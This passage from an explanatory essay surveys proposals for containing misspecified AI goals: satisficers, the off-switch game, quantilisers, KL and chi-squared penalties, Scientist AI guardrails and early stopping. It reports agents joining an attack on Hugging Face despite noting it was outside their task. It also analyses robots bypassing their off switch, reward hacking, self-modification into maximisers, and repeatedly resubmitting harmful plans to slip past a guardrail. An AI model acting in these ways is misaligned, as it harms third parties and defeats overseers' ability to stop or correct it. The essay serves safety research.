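Error-incoherence can rise even when models become less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.1, while a larger one has 0.05 of each. Error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent, yet the larger model has less of both kinds of error.

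The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. This fits the researchers' view that developers have to work hard to make a network behave as an optimiser at all.

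Averaging several answers can make a model more coherent. With o4-mini, averaging E answers reduced the variance to about 1/E of the original and left the bias unchanged. If bias and variance each made up half of the error, averaging four answers would lower error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 50 to 20 percent. An agent usually can't average several attempts, because it can't undo its actions, but the researchers expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect.

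Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, they tested models on tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training objective was close to the intended one. They worry that if the objective is badly specified, more capable models will make fewer errors of other kinds, and most of the remaining error will come from the gap between the objective and the intended goal. The fear of maximisers is about badly specified objectives, so these experiments are only weak evidence against it.

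Inconsistent results also don't prove that a system has no goal. A burglar who breaks into a different house each night has the same goal each time, even if nobody can predict which house he will choose next.

### A machine that knows its goal is wrong

A capable system might notice that its objective is badly specified. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks this undermines many stories about literal-minded machines. He imagines a superintelligent gardening machine whose planning system is certain that it must use a flamethrower to pick strawberries. The machine knows that the strawberries will arrive in the kitchen as charcoal, can hear the people there protesting, and knows that its programming is faulty. Loosemore argues that it would have to treat its planning system as infallible to carry on, and he finds it ludicrous to expect this of a superintelligence.

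The usual reply is that understanding what someone intended is different from being motivated by it. People know that evolution favoured desires that led to more children, but many use contraception without feeling they are making a mistake. In the same way, a machine could understand that its designers wanted edible strawberries and still pursue only what its goal system rewards.

If a machine uses the same understanding to interpret its instruction and to judge its plans, it will probably see what is wrong with the flamethrower and choose something else. If a separate, fixed formula scores the plans, the scores stay the same even when the machine knows the formula is wrong. Language models that take instructions in words are closer to the first design, which helps Loosemore's case. But in the Hugging Face incident, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then took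 part anyway, which shows that understanding the task isn't enough.

The philosopher Carlsmith considers how far a safe system's motives need to resemble ours. He is responding to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a complicated mix of strange drives, which will be disastrous in more powerful systems. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his essay, thinks this concern is serious but is less pessimistic than they are.

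One of his reasons is that language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before developers train them to behave well. By contrast, natural selection couldn't direct people's motives at genetic fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. Carlsmith accepts that a system can know a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks that learning these concepts early makes them more likely to shape its motives. He adds that when current systems misbehave, they mostly do so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task.

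Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI systems' motives are strange underneath. But he argues that only systems that optimise the long-term future extremely hard would need exactly the right values. A system that safely follows instructions can have odder motives, as long as it refuses to do things like resist shutdown or seize power. It doesn't have to refuse for human reasons, and it only has to refuse in the situations it actually meets. He compares such a system to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it misreads specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

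This standard is lower but still hard to meet. A system with some long-term aims may find a harmful option that its refusals don't cover, and developers may not get a chance to correct a failure the first time it matters. Carlsmith also warns that strange motives make behaviour harder to predict. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives to refuse power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a recognisable aim, which fits his account, but few refused to take part.

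### Dangerous plans without a dangerous planner

All these objections concern what a system wants or how it behaves. But a plan can be dangerous because of how it was selected, even if the system that produced it doesn't want power or care whether anyone carries out the plan. Suppose a program generates ten million plans for making paperclips and returns the one with the highest expected output. Each plan has a one-in-a-million chance of involving disabling anyone who might interfere, and plans that do so score higher than all the others. A plan chosen at random is almost certainly harmless, but the plan the program returns has a 99.995 percent chance of being one that disables people.

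A person who reads the plan can still reject it if they understand what it would do. This protection disappears if the program carries out its own plans. The argument also depends on the search covering enough plans, and scoring them accurately enough, to find the dangerous ones.

Marklund and colleagues use the same idea in their theorems about how much a safe objective has to specify. They define the agent's policy as one that earns the highest expected score on the proxy in its true environment. The results therefore don't depend on whether the agent has desires or on how it found the policy.

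But the theorems do depend on something having found that policy. As Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, developers often stop reinforcement learning early and release the system with frozen parameters. Such a system is "not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective at deployment time", so the theorems don't show whether it is safe. Some people worry that it may still behave as if it were optimising one. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

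## Goals that can be met, and goals left open

Even if training rarely produces true maximisers, designers may want goals that stay safe when a system pursues them very thoroughly. They could give the system a goal it can finish, or leave it unsure what the goal is so that it has a reason to ask.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they lack the time and information to compare every option. Someone selling a house, for example, may decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, even though a better one might come later.

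Discussions of AI usually apply the threshold to expected utility. Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is 9. The agent meets this threshold once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. Unlike a maximiser with a ceiling on its utility, it doesn't need to count them again.

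The threshold excludes only plans that achieve too little, so it allows both buying a box of ten paperclips and seizing the world's steel supply. A satisficer is indifferent between the two, so its choice depends on something other than its goal, such as the order in which it generates plans. The house seller's first acceptable offer is usually an ordinary one because it comes from an ordinary buyer, but when a program invents its own plans, nothing similar makes its first acceptable plan an ordinary one.

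Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser with the same abilities can expect at least as much utility as the satisficer could, so the change meets the satisficer's threshold whenever some other plan does. It may also be the easiest plan to find, since the new maximiser would work out the details. Building a separate maximiser to help would meet the threshold for the same reason, and the helper might keep going long after the satisficer had met its threshold.

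The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the "want" in Armstrong's title. A satisficer that considered the box of paperclips first would buy it and stop, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser instead.

### Too much as well as too little

A homeostatic goal penalises excess too. The name comes from the way a body keeps its temperature or salt level within a healthy range. A simple version is

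utility = −(x − target)².

If the target is 100 paperclips, an agent scores 0 for making exactly 100, −100 for making 90 or 110, and −810,000 for making 1,000. It would therefore score very badly if it turned itself into a paperclip maximiser.

The agent still maximises its expected utility, which uncertainty lowers. That expected utility is −(average − target)² minus the variance of its output, x. If x averages the target of 100 with a standard deviation of 2, the expected utility is −4. Halving the standard deviation raises it to −1, and halving it again raises it to −0.25. The agent therefore has some reason to control whatever makes its output unpredictable, including people. These gains shrink quickly, so a small penalty for effort could make it stop, as it did for the agent that kept checking its paperclips.

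Combining several such goals makes an agent balance them. Suppose it has 16 units to divide between food and water. If its utility is the total, putting all 16 into food is as good as an even split. If it has a target of 10 for each and its penalty is the sum of the squared distances from those targets, the even split scores −8 and all food scores −136. The agent then does best by giving each unit to whichever need is further from its target.

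Logarithms had a similar effect in the earlier budget examples, where they kept some of each attribute. But a sum of logarithms always rises with a bigger budget, so the agent always has a use for more. The two targets here need only 20 units, so a budget of 1,000 would help only as insurance against future shortages.

### Keeping several scores apart

In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles, for example, might learn to use tools, quarry stone and eventually run a pebble company. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues pointed out that this agent closely resembles the paperclip maximiser. They want agents to receive several rewards and keep them separate instead of adding them up.

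Part of the argument comes from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal pursues food, water, company and relief from pain, and how much each matters depends on the animal's current state. It has to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. The body has several signals for salt alone, including ones from taste receptors and from detectors that monitor the blood.

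They also point out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three plans score as follows.

| Plan | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 |
| Safe | 0 | 10 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the mixed plan always scores 4 and one of the other plans always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the mixed plan. An agent that ranked plans by the lower of their two scores would select it, but the lower score is also a single number, so the example is evidence against weighted sums more than against single scores. A stricter rule, under which the slightest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed, is harder to express as one number.

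Separate scores may also help an agent notice an unfamiliar trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a responsible person or, if it can't reach one, shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review.

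This proposal changes how an agent makes trade-offs, but the agent still looks for the best available trade-off, and anything missing from its list of objectives remains unprotected. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. They claim only that separate objectives would make such a system easier to understand.

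### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents whose task doesn't involve maximising anything. The user gives the agent an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable expected results. For example, an instruction to buy ten oranges or apples for at most €1 each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of oranges, apples and cost.

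When there is only one quantity to track, the algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest totals it can expect after each action in each situation.

2. It picks a candidate action by any method it likes. If that action would take the expected total outside the aspiration, the agent mixes it at random with another that pulls the other way.

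3. It acts, observes the result, and adjusts its aspiration to fit what it can still achieve. It repeats the last two steps until the task ends.

With several quantities, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents replace the ranges.

*Aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* introduces the simplest case, in which the agent makes the expected value of one quantity equal a target. Suppose the target is 10 paperclips and the agent can use either a machine that makes 6 or one that makes 16. It uses the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so the expected number is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 16 = 10. This meets the agent's aspiration exactly, although the agent never actually makes 10 paperclips.

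Luck can cause a similar gap. Suppose a machine makes 3 or 5 paperclips on the first day, with equal probability, and the agent can order up to 12 more on the second. Before the first day, the expected total is between 4 and 16, depending on how many the agent will order, so an aspiration of 10 is halfway up the range. The algorithm keeps this relative position and orders 6 more in either case, for a total of 9 or 11. A person would probably order 7 after a first day of 3, or 5 after a first day of 5, to reach exactly 10. The general scheme would allow that too, because it requires only that the average total equal the aspiration.

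Dima and colleagues prove that the expected result will fall within the aspiration if the aspiration is achievable and the agent has a correct model of its environment. The model must have a finite number of states, and the agent must never return to a state it has left. Including the time in each state prevents such returns. The calculation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions, but that number is enormous in any realistic setting. Reinforcement learning could approximate the calculation, though this would weaken the guarantee. Preliminary experiments with a single quantity were promising.

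An aspiration with an upper limit avoids Armstrong's problem, since an agent that became a paperclip maximiser would overshoot. It can also set an acceptable chance of success, such as at least 95 percent, so the agent doesn't have to try to gain the last few percent. But it doesn't restrict the means, so an agent could take over a factory and still make an average of ten paperclips.

Dima and colleagues suggest using the agent's remaining freedom of choice to make it more cautious. It could favour actions that reduce the variance of the result or resemble what people usually do. It could also avoid situations where a malfunction would let it make the world very unpredictable. They advise against optimising these criteria fully, since that could bring back the original problem. The agent would instead choose at random, with safer actions more likely. How well this works depends on the criteria,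 and the proof doesn't cover whether they make the agent safe.

### A machine that doesn't know its goal

All these designs require someone to state the goal at the start. Russell and several colleagues have proposed that the machine should try to do what a person wants while remaining uncertain what that is. It would treat the person's behaviour as evidence of what they want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such a machine would let someone switch it off. An ordinary robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In the paper's game, a robot can take a possible action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

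Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for their decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore waits, since that option has the highest expected value of the three.

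This works because the person's decision depends on the value of the action. If lightning hit the switch half the time instead, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person in this game always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage equals the smaller of the expected gain from good actions (here, 6) and the expected loss from bad ones (here, 8).

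### Certain machines and fallible people

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can become a disadvantage if the person makes mistakes. The next table uses the same two values and assumes that the person makes the wrong decision equally often in either case.

| Chance that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
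|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

At 99 percent certainty, the robot gains only 0.2 by consulting someone who never errs, and it acts alone if the person errs more than about 2 percent of the time. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, so any chance of a mistaken refusal will make it bypass the switch. Benavoli et al. (2025), in *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game*, consider several kinds of imperfectly rational people and also find that a machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

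Bypassing the switch can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a person would wrongly stop the action worth +10 about 12 percent of the time but would wrongly allow the one worth −20 only 2 percent of the time. For the robot that is 60 percent sure, waiting would then be worth 5.1.

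An extremely uncertain robot would have no basis for choosing which actions to propose, so making it that uncertain isn't a solution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

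A robot that keeps learning about people will usually become more certain and so less willing to defer. This is harmless if its beliefs are accurate, since an action it considers 99 percent likely to be good will turn out well 99 times in 100. The danger is that it becomes confident in something false. If its designers never included the possibility that people care about pedestrians, it cannot learn this from any amount of evidence about parcels. The designers have then repeated the original mistake of leaving something out of the goal, this time by leaving it out of the list of goals the robot considers possible.

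Neth (2025) raises a related objection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, that a machine may not value learning and, even if it does, may not learn people's actual preferences. The theorem assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly, and a real system might do neither.

The person may also lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the machine and the person have different information, their best joint strategy can include the machine avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose only the person can see a warning light, and the machine sometimes has proof that an action is safe despite the light but cannot share it. If the machine waits, a sensible person who sees the light will switch it off, so it serves the person better by acting. More communication never lowers their shared expected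 payoff, but limited communication can make the machine defer less often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another gap. In their game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person's decision. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

### Choices without a ranking

So far, the robot has assumed there is a correct answer to what the person wants. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that for some important questions, no complete ranking of outcomes fits our strongest ethical convictions.

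His examples concern populations. If we maximise total wellbeing, 200,000 people with barely tolerable lives, worth 1 each, count as better than 1,000 very happy people at 100 each, because the totals are 200,000 and 100,000. If we maximise average wellbeing instead, adding one horribly tortured person at −1,000 to the happy thousand counts as better than adding 10,000 people at 90, because the average falls to 98.9 in the first case and 90.9 in the second. Philosophers have proved that every complete ranking of populations violates at least one of several principles that most people find compelling.

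Eckersley proposes that systems making high-stakes decisions treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. Suppose our convictions imply that B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Leaving only A and C unranked doesn't remove the circle, because the other two judgements already put C above A. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle must stay unranked. Another option is to give each judgement a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that A is better than B.

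Learning the objective from people doesn't remove the problem if the result is still a complete ranking, because people's own judgements contain the same conflicts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise rejects the assumption that one precise utility function can describe what people want. ("Non-Archimedean" utilities allow some things to matter so much that no quantity of something lesser can make up for losing them.)

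The hard part is deciding what a machine should do when it can't rank its options. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for an option that is clearly better, but considers none of these ideal. Doing nothing is one of the options, and in a hospital short of doctors it may be among the worst. Asking a person is better if there is time, though people may give the machine the same conflicting answers.

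### Prediction without a goal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose not giving the most capable systems any goals. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked about a new drug, the system would estimate the chance that the drug works, but it wouldn't try to get the drug approved.

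Predictions can still influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win may change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make them come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the system's training objective independent of its effects on the world. They would also ask it to predict what would happen if it didn't exist or nobody saw its answer. Because the objective has a single best solution, they expect the system to get closer to the correct probabilities with more computing power, whereas an agent may use that power to find new ways to exploit its reward.

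Besides helping researchers, the system could act as a guardrail for agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability were low enough. Bengio and colleagues call the design safe, but it is a research plan, and its safety depends partly on whether training produces a system with no goals of its own.

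Even if it does, a user could still pursue a goal by having a good predictor score millions of plans and carrying out the one with the highest score, which brings back the danger of selecting from a very large set. The guardrail has a similar problem. Suppose it approves one in a hundred harmful actions, and its errors are independent. An agent that submits 300 versions of a harmful plan then has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one approved. The guardrail would need to be much more accurate, or to limit how often an agent can try again. Bengio and colleagues want the system to estimate how reliable its own answers are, which would help if those estimates were lowest for the plans it misjudged.

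### Changing the goal along the way

Designers who still want an agent could keep revising its goal. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues concern an objective that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest three ways to improve on a fixed objective: designers can give feedback as they watch the agent work, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can look for evidence of people's wishes in its surroundings.

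In the simplified version of the proof, the designer needed 2.3 million bits to cover a million groups of outcomes, only one of which would be attainable. If the agent could first find out which group was attainable and then ask about that one, the designer would need to supply only about 2.3 bits, which would take at least three answers to yes-or-no questions. The agent would have to ask again whenever its situation changed, but only about outcomes it could bring about.

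Vamplew and colleagues propose a similar cycle. The system would prepare the best policy for each way of weighing its objectives, and its overseers would choose one, review the results and switch to another if necessary. They could change the trade-off without retraining the system, but they would have to change the system itself to add an objective that nobody had thought of.

A maximiser usually has a reason to preserve its current objective, but an agent that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to welcome revision, at least until it becomes confident. Revision also has to come in time. If the grid agent loosens the safety limits before asking, and the blackout happens before anyone reviews its work, a better objective will come too late to prevent it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual revision would prevent a catastrophe.

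## Limits on how hard a system optimises

Designers could also keep a flawed goal but limit how hard the machine pursues it. They would need to know where the goal is fairly reliable, but not what is wrong with it. It is usually reliable for the ordinary actions people already take.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantiliser*. It works in four steps:

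1. Designers choose a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. It might reflect how likely a person would be to take that action.

2. They choose a fraction q, such as 0.01.

3. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, until those it has kept make up a fraction q of the base distribution.

4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

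If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser, though it still can't take an action the base distribution rules out.

Suppose the base distribution contains 10,000 equally likely plans for making paperclips, and the plan with the highest score disables anyone who might interfere. A maximiser always picks that plan, while a random draw picks it 1 time in 10,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it picks the harmful one 1 time in 100.

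Keeping only the highest-scoring 1 percent of the base distribution makes each remaining plan at most 100 times more likely. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the base distribution, even if every harmful plan scores highly. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, quantilising is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit, because a harmful plan has only 100 chances to be drawn. But if scores follow a standard normal distribution, its average score is 2.51, while the quantiliser's is 2.67.

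Demski and Garrabrant describe the guarantee in terms of overestimation. If the proxy overestimates the value of base actions by c on average, it overestimates the value of the quantiliser's choices by at most c/q on average. In the earlier example of a sensor that sticks, 1 option in 1,000 had an error of 100, so c was 0.1. For the top 1 percent, the limit is 10, which is the gap in that example between the average score of 12.4 and the average true value of 2.4.

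A designer who knew the average hidden harm under the base distribution could choose the q that gives the best guaranteed result. The next table assumes that this harm is 0.01 and that scores are normally distributed.

| Fraction kept | Average score | Greatest possible average harm | Guaranteed average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
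| 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Keeping about 3 percent is best here. But if the designer has underestimated the harm and it averages 0.1, keeping 3 percent guarantees only −1.07. Keeping about the top fifth would then be best, with a guaranteed 0.90.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The safety of this approach depends on the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. A language model trained on human writing is an obvious candidate, but that writing describes crimes as well as ordinary work.

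A base distribution can also look safe because hidden benefits cancel hidden harms. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 plans have a hidden benefit of a million and another 50 have a hidden harm of a million. The average hidden effect is zero. But the top 100 plans by score might include all the harmful ones and none of the beneficial ones, for an average loss of 500,000. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantiliser's guarantee requires a limit on hidden benefits. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the harms have a limit but the benefits don't, either imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

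Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which the designer wanted a high score achieved without trapping the ball between two bumpers.

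Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and got worse true results than the quantilisers. Quantilisers substantially outperformed plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, when they learned from the top 1 percent of recordings. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1 percent of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games.

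Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If each of a quantiliser's choices carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, 100 independent choices carry a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1 percent for the same number of choices from the base distribution. Harm that takes several steps can be worse. If a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1 in 100, people would do all three by chance one time in a million. A quantiliser that chose the whole sequence at once with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000. But one that chose each step separately could take all three with certainty, because each action alone makes up the top 1 percent of its distribution.

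A quantiliser may also create something less restrained than itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it has no special reason to keep its method when it rewrites itself or builds another agent. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will avoid handing its work to a maximiser if such plans are very rare in the base distribution. This improves on the satisficer, which could become a maximiser without breaking any rule. But programmers routinely run optimisation software. If 1 in 200 ordinary plans involves running a maximiser, and those plans score highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will choose one of them half the time.

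Some critics argue that a quantiliser is little different from a maximiser limited to short plans. Suppose the base distribution consists of computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. A 20-bit program then has a probability of about one in a million, so a quantiliser with q set to that probability can find the best one. A maximiser allowed only 20 bits could number a million random draws from the base distribution and name the best, so the two agents achieve similar scores. This matters if a short instruction can start something powerful, as "run this program" can. But a distribution of human actions needn't give short programs such high probability, and similar scores don't imply similar harm.

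### Penalties for leaving ordinary behaviour

Developers of language models use a related limit, a penalty of β × KL for moving away from the original model. Marklund and colleagues show that the optimal policy under this penalty is the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway example, with power 1/β.

Suppose that one harmful plan has an original probability of 1 in 10,000 and scores 10 points more than all the others, which score equally. Its probability rises to 1.5 percent if β is 2 and to 69 percent if β is 1. The penalty discourages a large average change, but it sets no fixed limit on how much more likely one plan can become.

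The table compares three ways of measuring the change. Each limit is just loose enough to allow a quantiliser with q = 0.01. The chi-squared divergence is the average, under the original distribution, of (new probability/original probability − 1)².

| What the limit applies to | Size of the limit | Highest new probability for a 1-in-10,000 plan |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 57% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 10% |
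| Increase in any one plan's probability | 100 times | 1% |

A KL penalty can fail completely when the reward has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. If errors in the reward cause the heavy tail, such policies may be no better than the original model.

Suppose the chance that a model's response scores above t is 1/t³. Responses scoring above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If the model is changed to give such responses one time in 1,000 and otherwise behave as before, its KL divergence from the original is only 0.03 nats, but its average reward is at least 1,000. If it instead gives responses scoring above a billion one time in 100,000, the average reward is at least 10,000 and the divergence falls to 0.0005 nats. If the reward is normally distributed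 instead, raising the average by m standard deviations requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats.

Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic, but in this example 999 responses in 1,000 are unchanged. The model becomes much worse only if the rare responses are terrible. They found light tails in the existing reward models they tested, and capping the reward would remove the unlimited gains. If all scores lay within a range of 10 points, a shift of 0.03 nats could raise the average by only about 1.3 points.

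Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty based on chi-squared divergence instead. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under a reference policy, such as one that imitates people. Measuring each reward in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)].

The proxy is a mixture of the true reward and an uncorrelated error, and a change in behaviour can raise the average error by at most the square root of the divergence. If r = 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1 with a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same gain takes a divergence of 4, the lower limit is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the new policy might be worse than the reference.

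This bound holds for heavy-tailed rewards too, as long as their variance is finite. The model that gives million-point responses one time in 1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹², whose square root is a million. The penalty would therefore far exceed the gain unless the proxy was almost perfect.

They also compare how often two policies end up in each situation and what they do there, whereas the usual penalty compares the actions the policies choose in each situation. Suppose a van driver turns onto a dangerous mountain road one time in 100, and a new policy always takes that road but otherwise drives identically. The policies differ in only one of 1,000 decisions, so the KL divergence averages 0.005 nats per decision. But the van now spends nearly all its time on a road where it used to spend 1 percent, so the chi-squared divergence under their comparison is about 99.

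Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on simulated traffic, Covid policy and insulin treatment, as well as on a language model trained with human feedback. The penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions. These tests go well beyond a toy problem. Developers still have to choose the size of the penalty, however, and the size the theorem recommends depends on r.

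Designers can also penalise changes in the world, measured against a baseline such as what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner helped to develop, subtracts points when the machine's ability to pursue a set of other goals changes. Smashing a vase might reduce that ability, and seizing a power station might increase it, so the penalty would discourage both. Such penalties can prevent harms that nobody has listed, but the baseline can cause problems. If a medical machine saves someone who would otherwise have died, the patient's survival departs from the baseline, so the machine may have a reason to undo its work. A strict penalty can also block useful changes, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model when the budget was used up.

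### When to stop

Penalties limit where a system ends up. Developers can also track how it changes during training and stop training partway. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why the true reward can rise and then fall, and to decide when to stop.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. All the achievable points form a shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction, and a policy earns more of it by moving further in that direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. But when the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to move along that side to keep raising the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

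Suppose a cleaning robot's proxy reward is 3 points for each room it cleans and 1 for each cupboard it empties. Its owners' true reward is also 3 for a clean room, but −1 for an emptied cupboard. There are four rooms and five cupboards, and the numbers the robot cleans and empties are daily averages, so they can be fractions. The robot starts by doing nothing. If it moves straight in the proxy's direction, it cleans three rooms for every cupboard it empties, which adds 10 points to the proxy and 8 to the true reward. When it is cleaning all four rooms, it is emptying 1.33 cupboards, and the true reward is 10.7. It can then raise the proxy only by emptying more cupboards. When it empties all five, the proxy has risen from 13.3 to 17, but the true reward has fallen to 7.

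The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the policy's direction of movement is more than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction, because the true reward might then be falling. In the robot's case, θ is 37°, so training stops if the angle exceeds 53°. Once the robot is cleaning all four rooms, further training would move it only towards emptying cupboards, which is 72° from the proxy's direction, so training stops there.

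Developers could apply the rule without seeing the true reward. They would stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement fell below sin θ (here 0.6) times its initial rate. Emptying cupboards gives only 0.32 times the initial rate. The same 0.6 appeared in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound with r = 0.8, because the cosine of the angle plays much the same role as the correlation.

The rule protects against every true reward within θ of the proxy, so it often stops too early. If the owners had valued empty cupboards as highly as the proxy scored them, the robot would have stopped at 13.3 when it could have reached 17. With a θ of 10 degrees, it would have continued. Choosing θ therefore requires knowing how wrong the proxy could be, including in situations that rarely arise.

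### Whether anyone can find the right limit

Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns a machine that starts from policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want, and then optimises a proxy subject to a KL penalty. For any limit on how much information the proxy may contain about human preferences, however small, some proxy within that limit and some amount of optimisation pressure will give a better result than the starting policies. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others.

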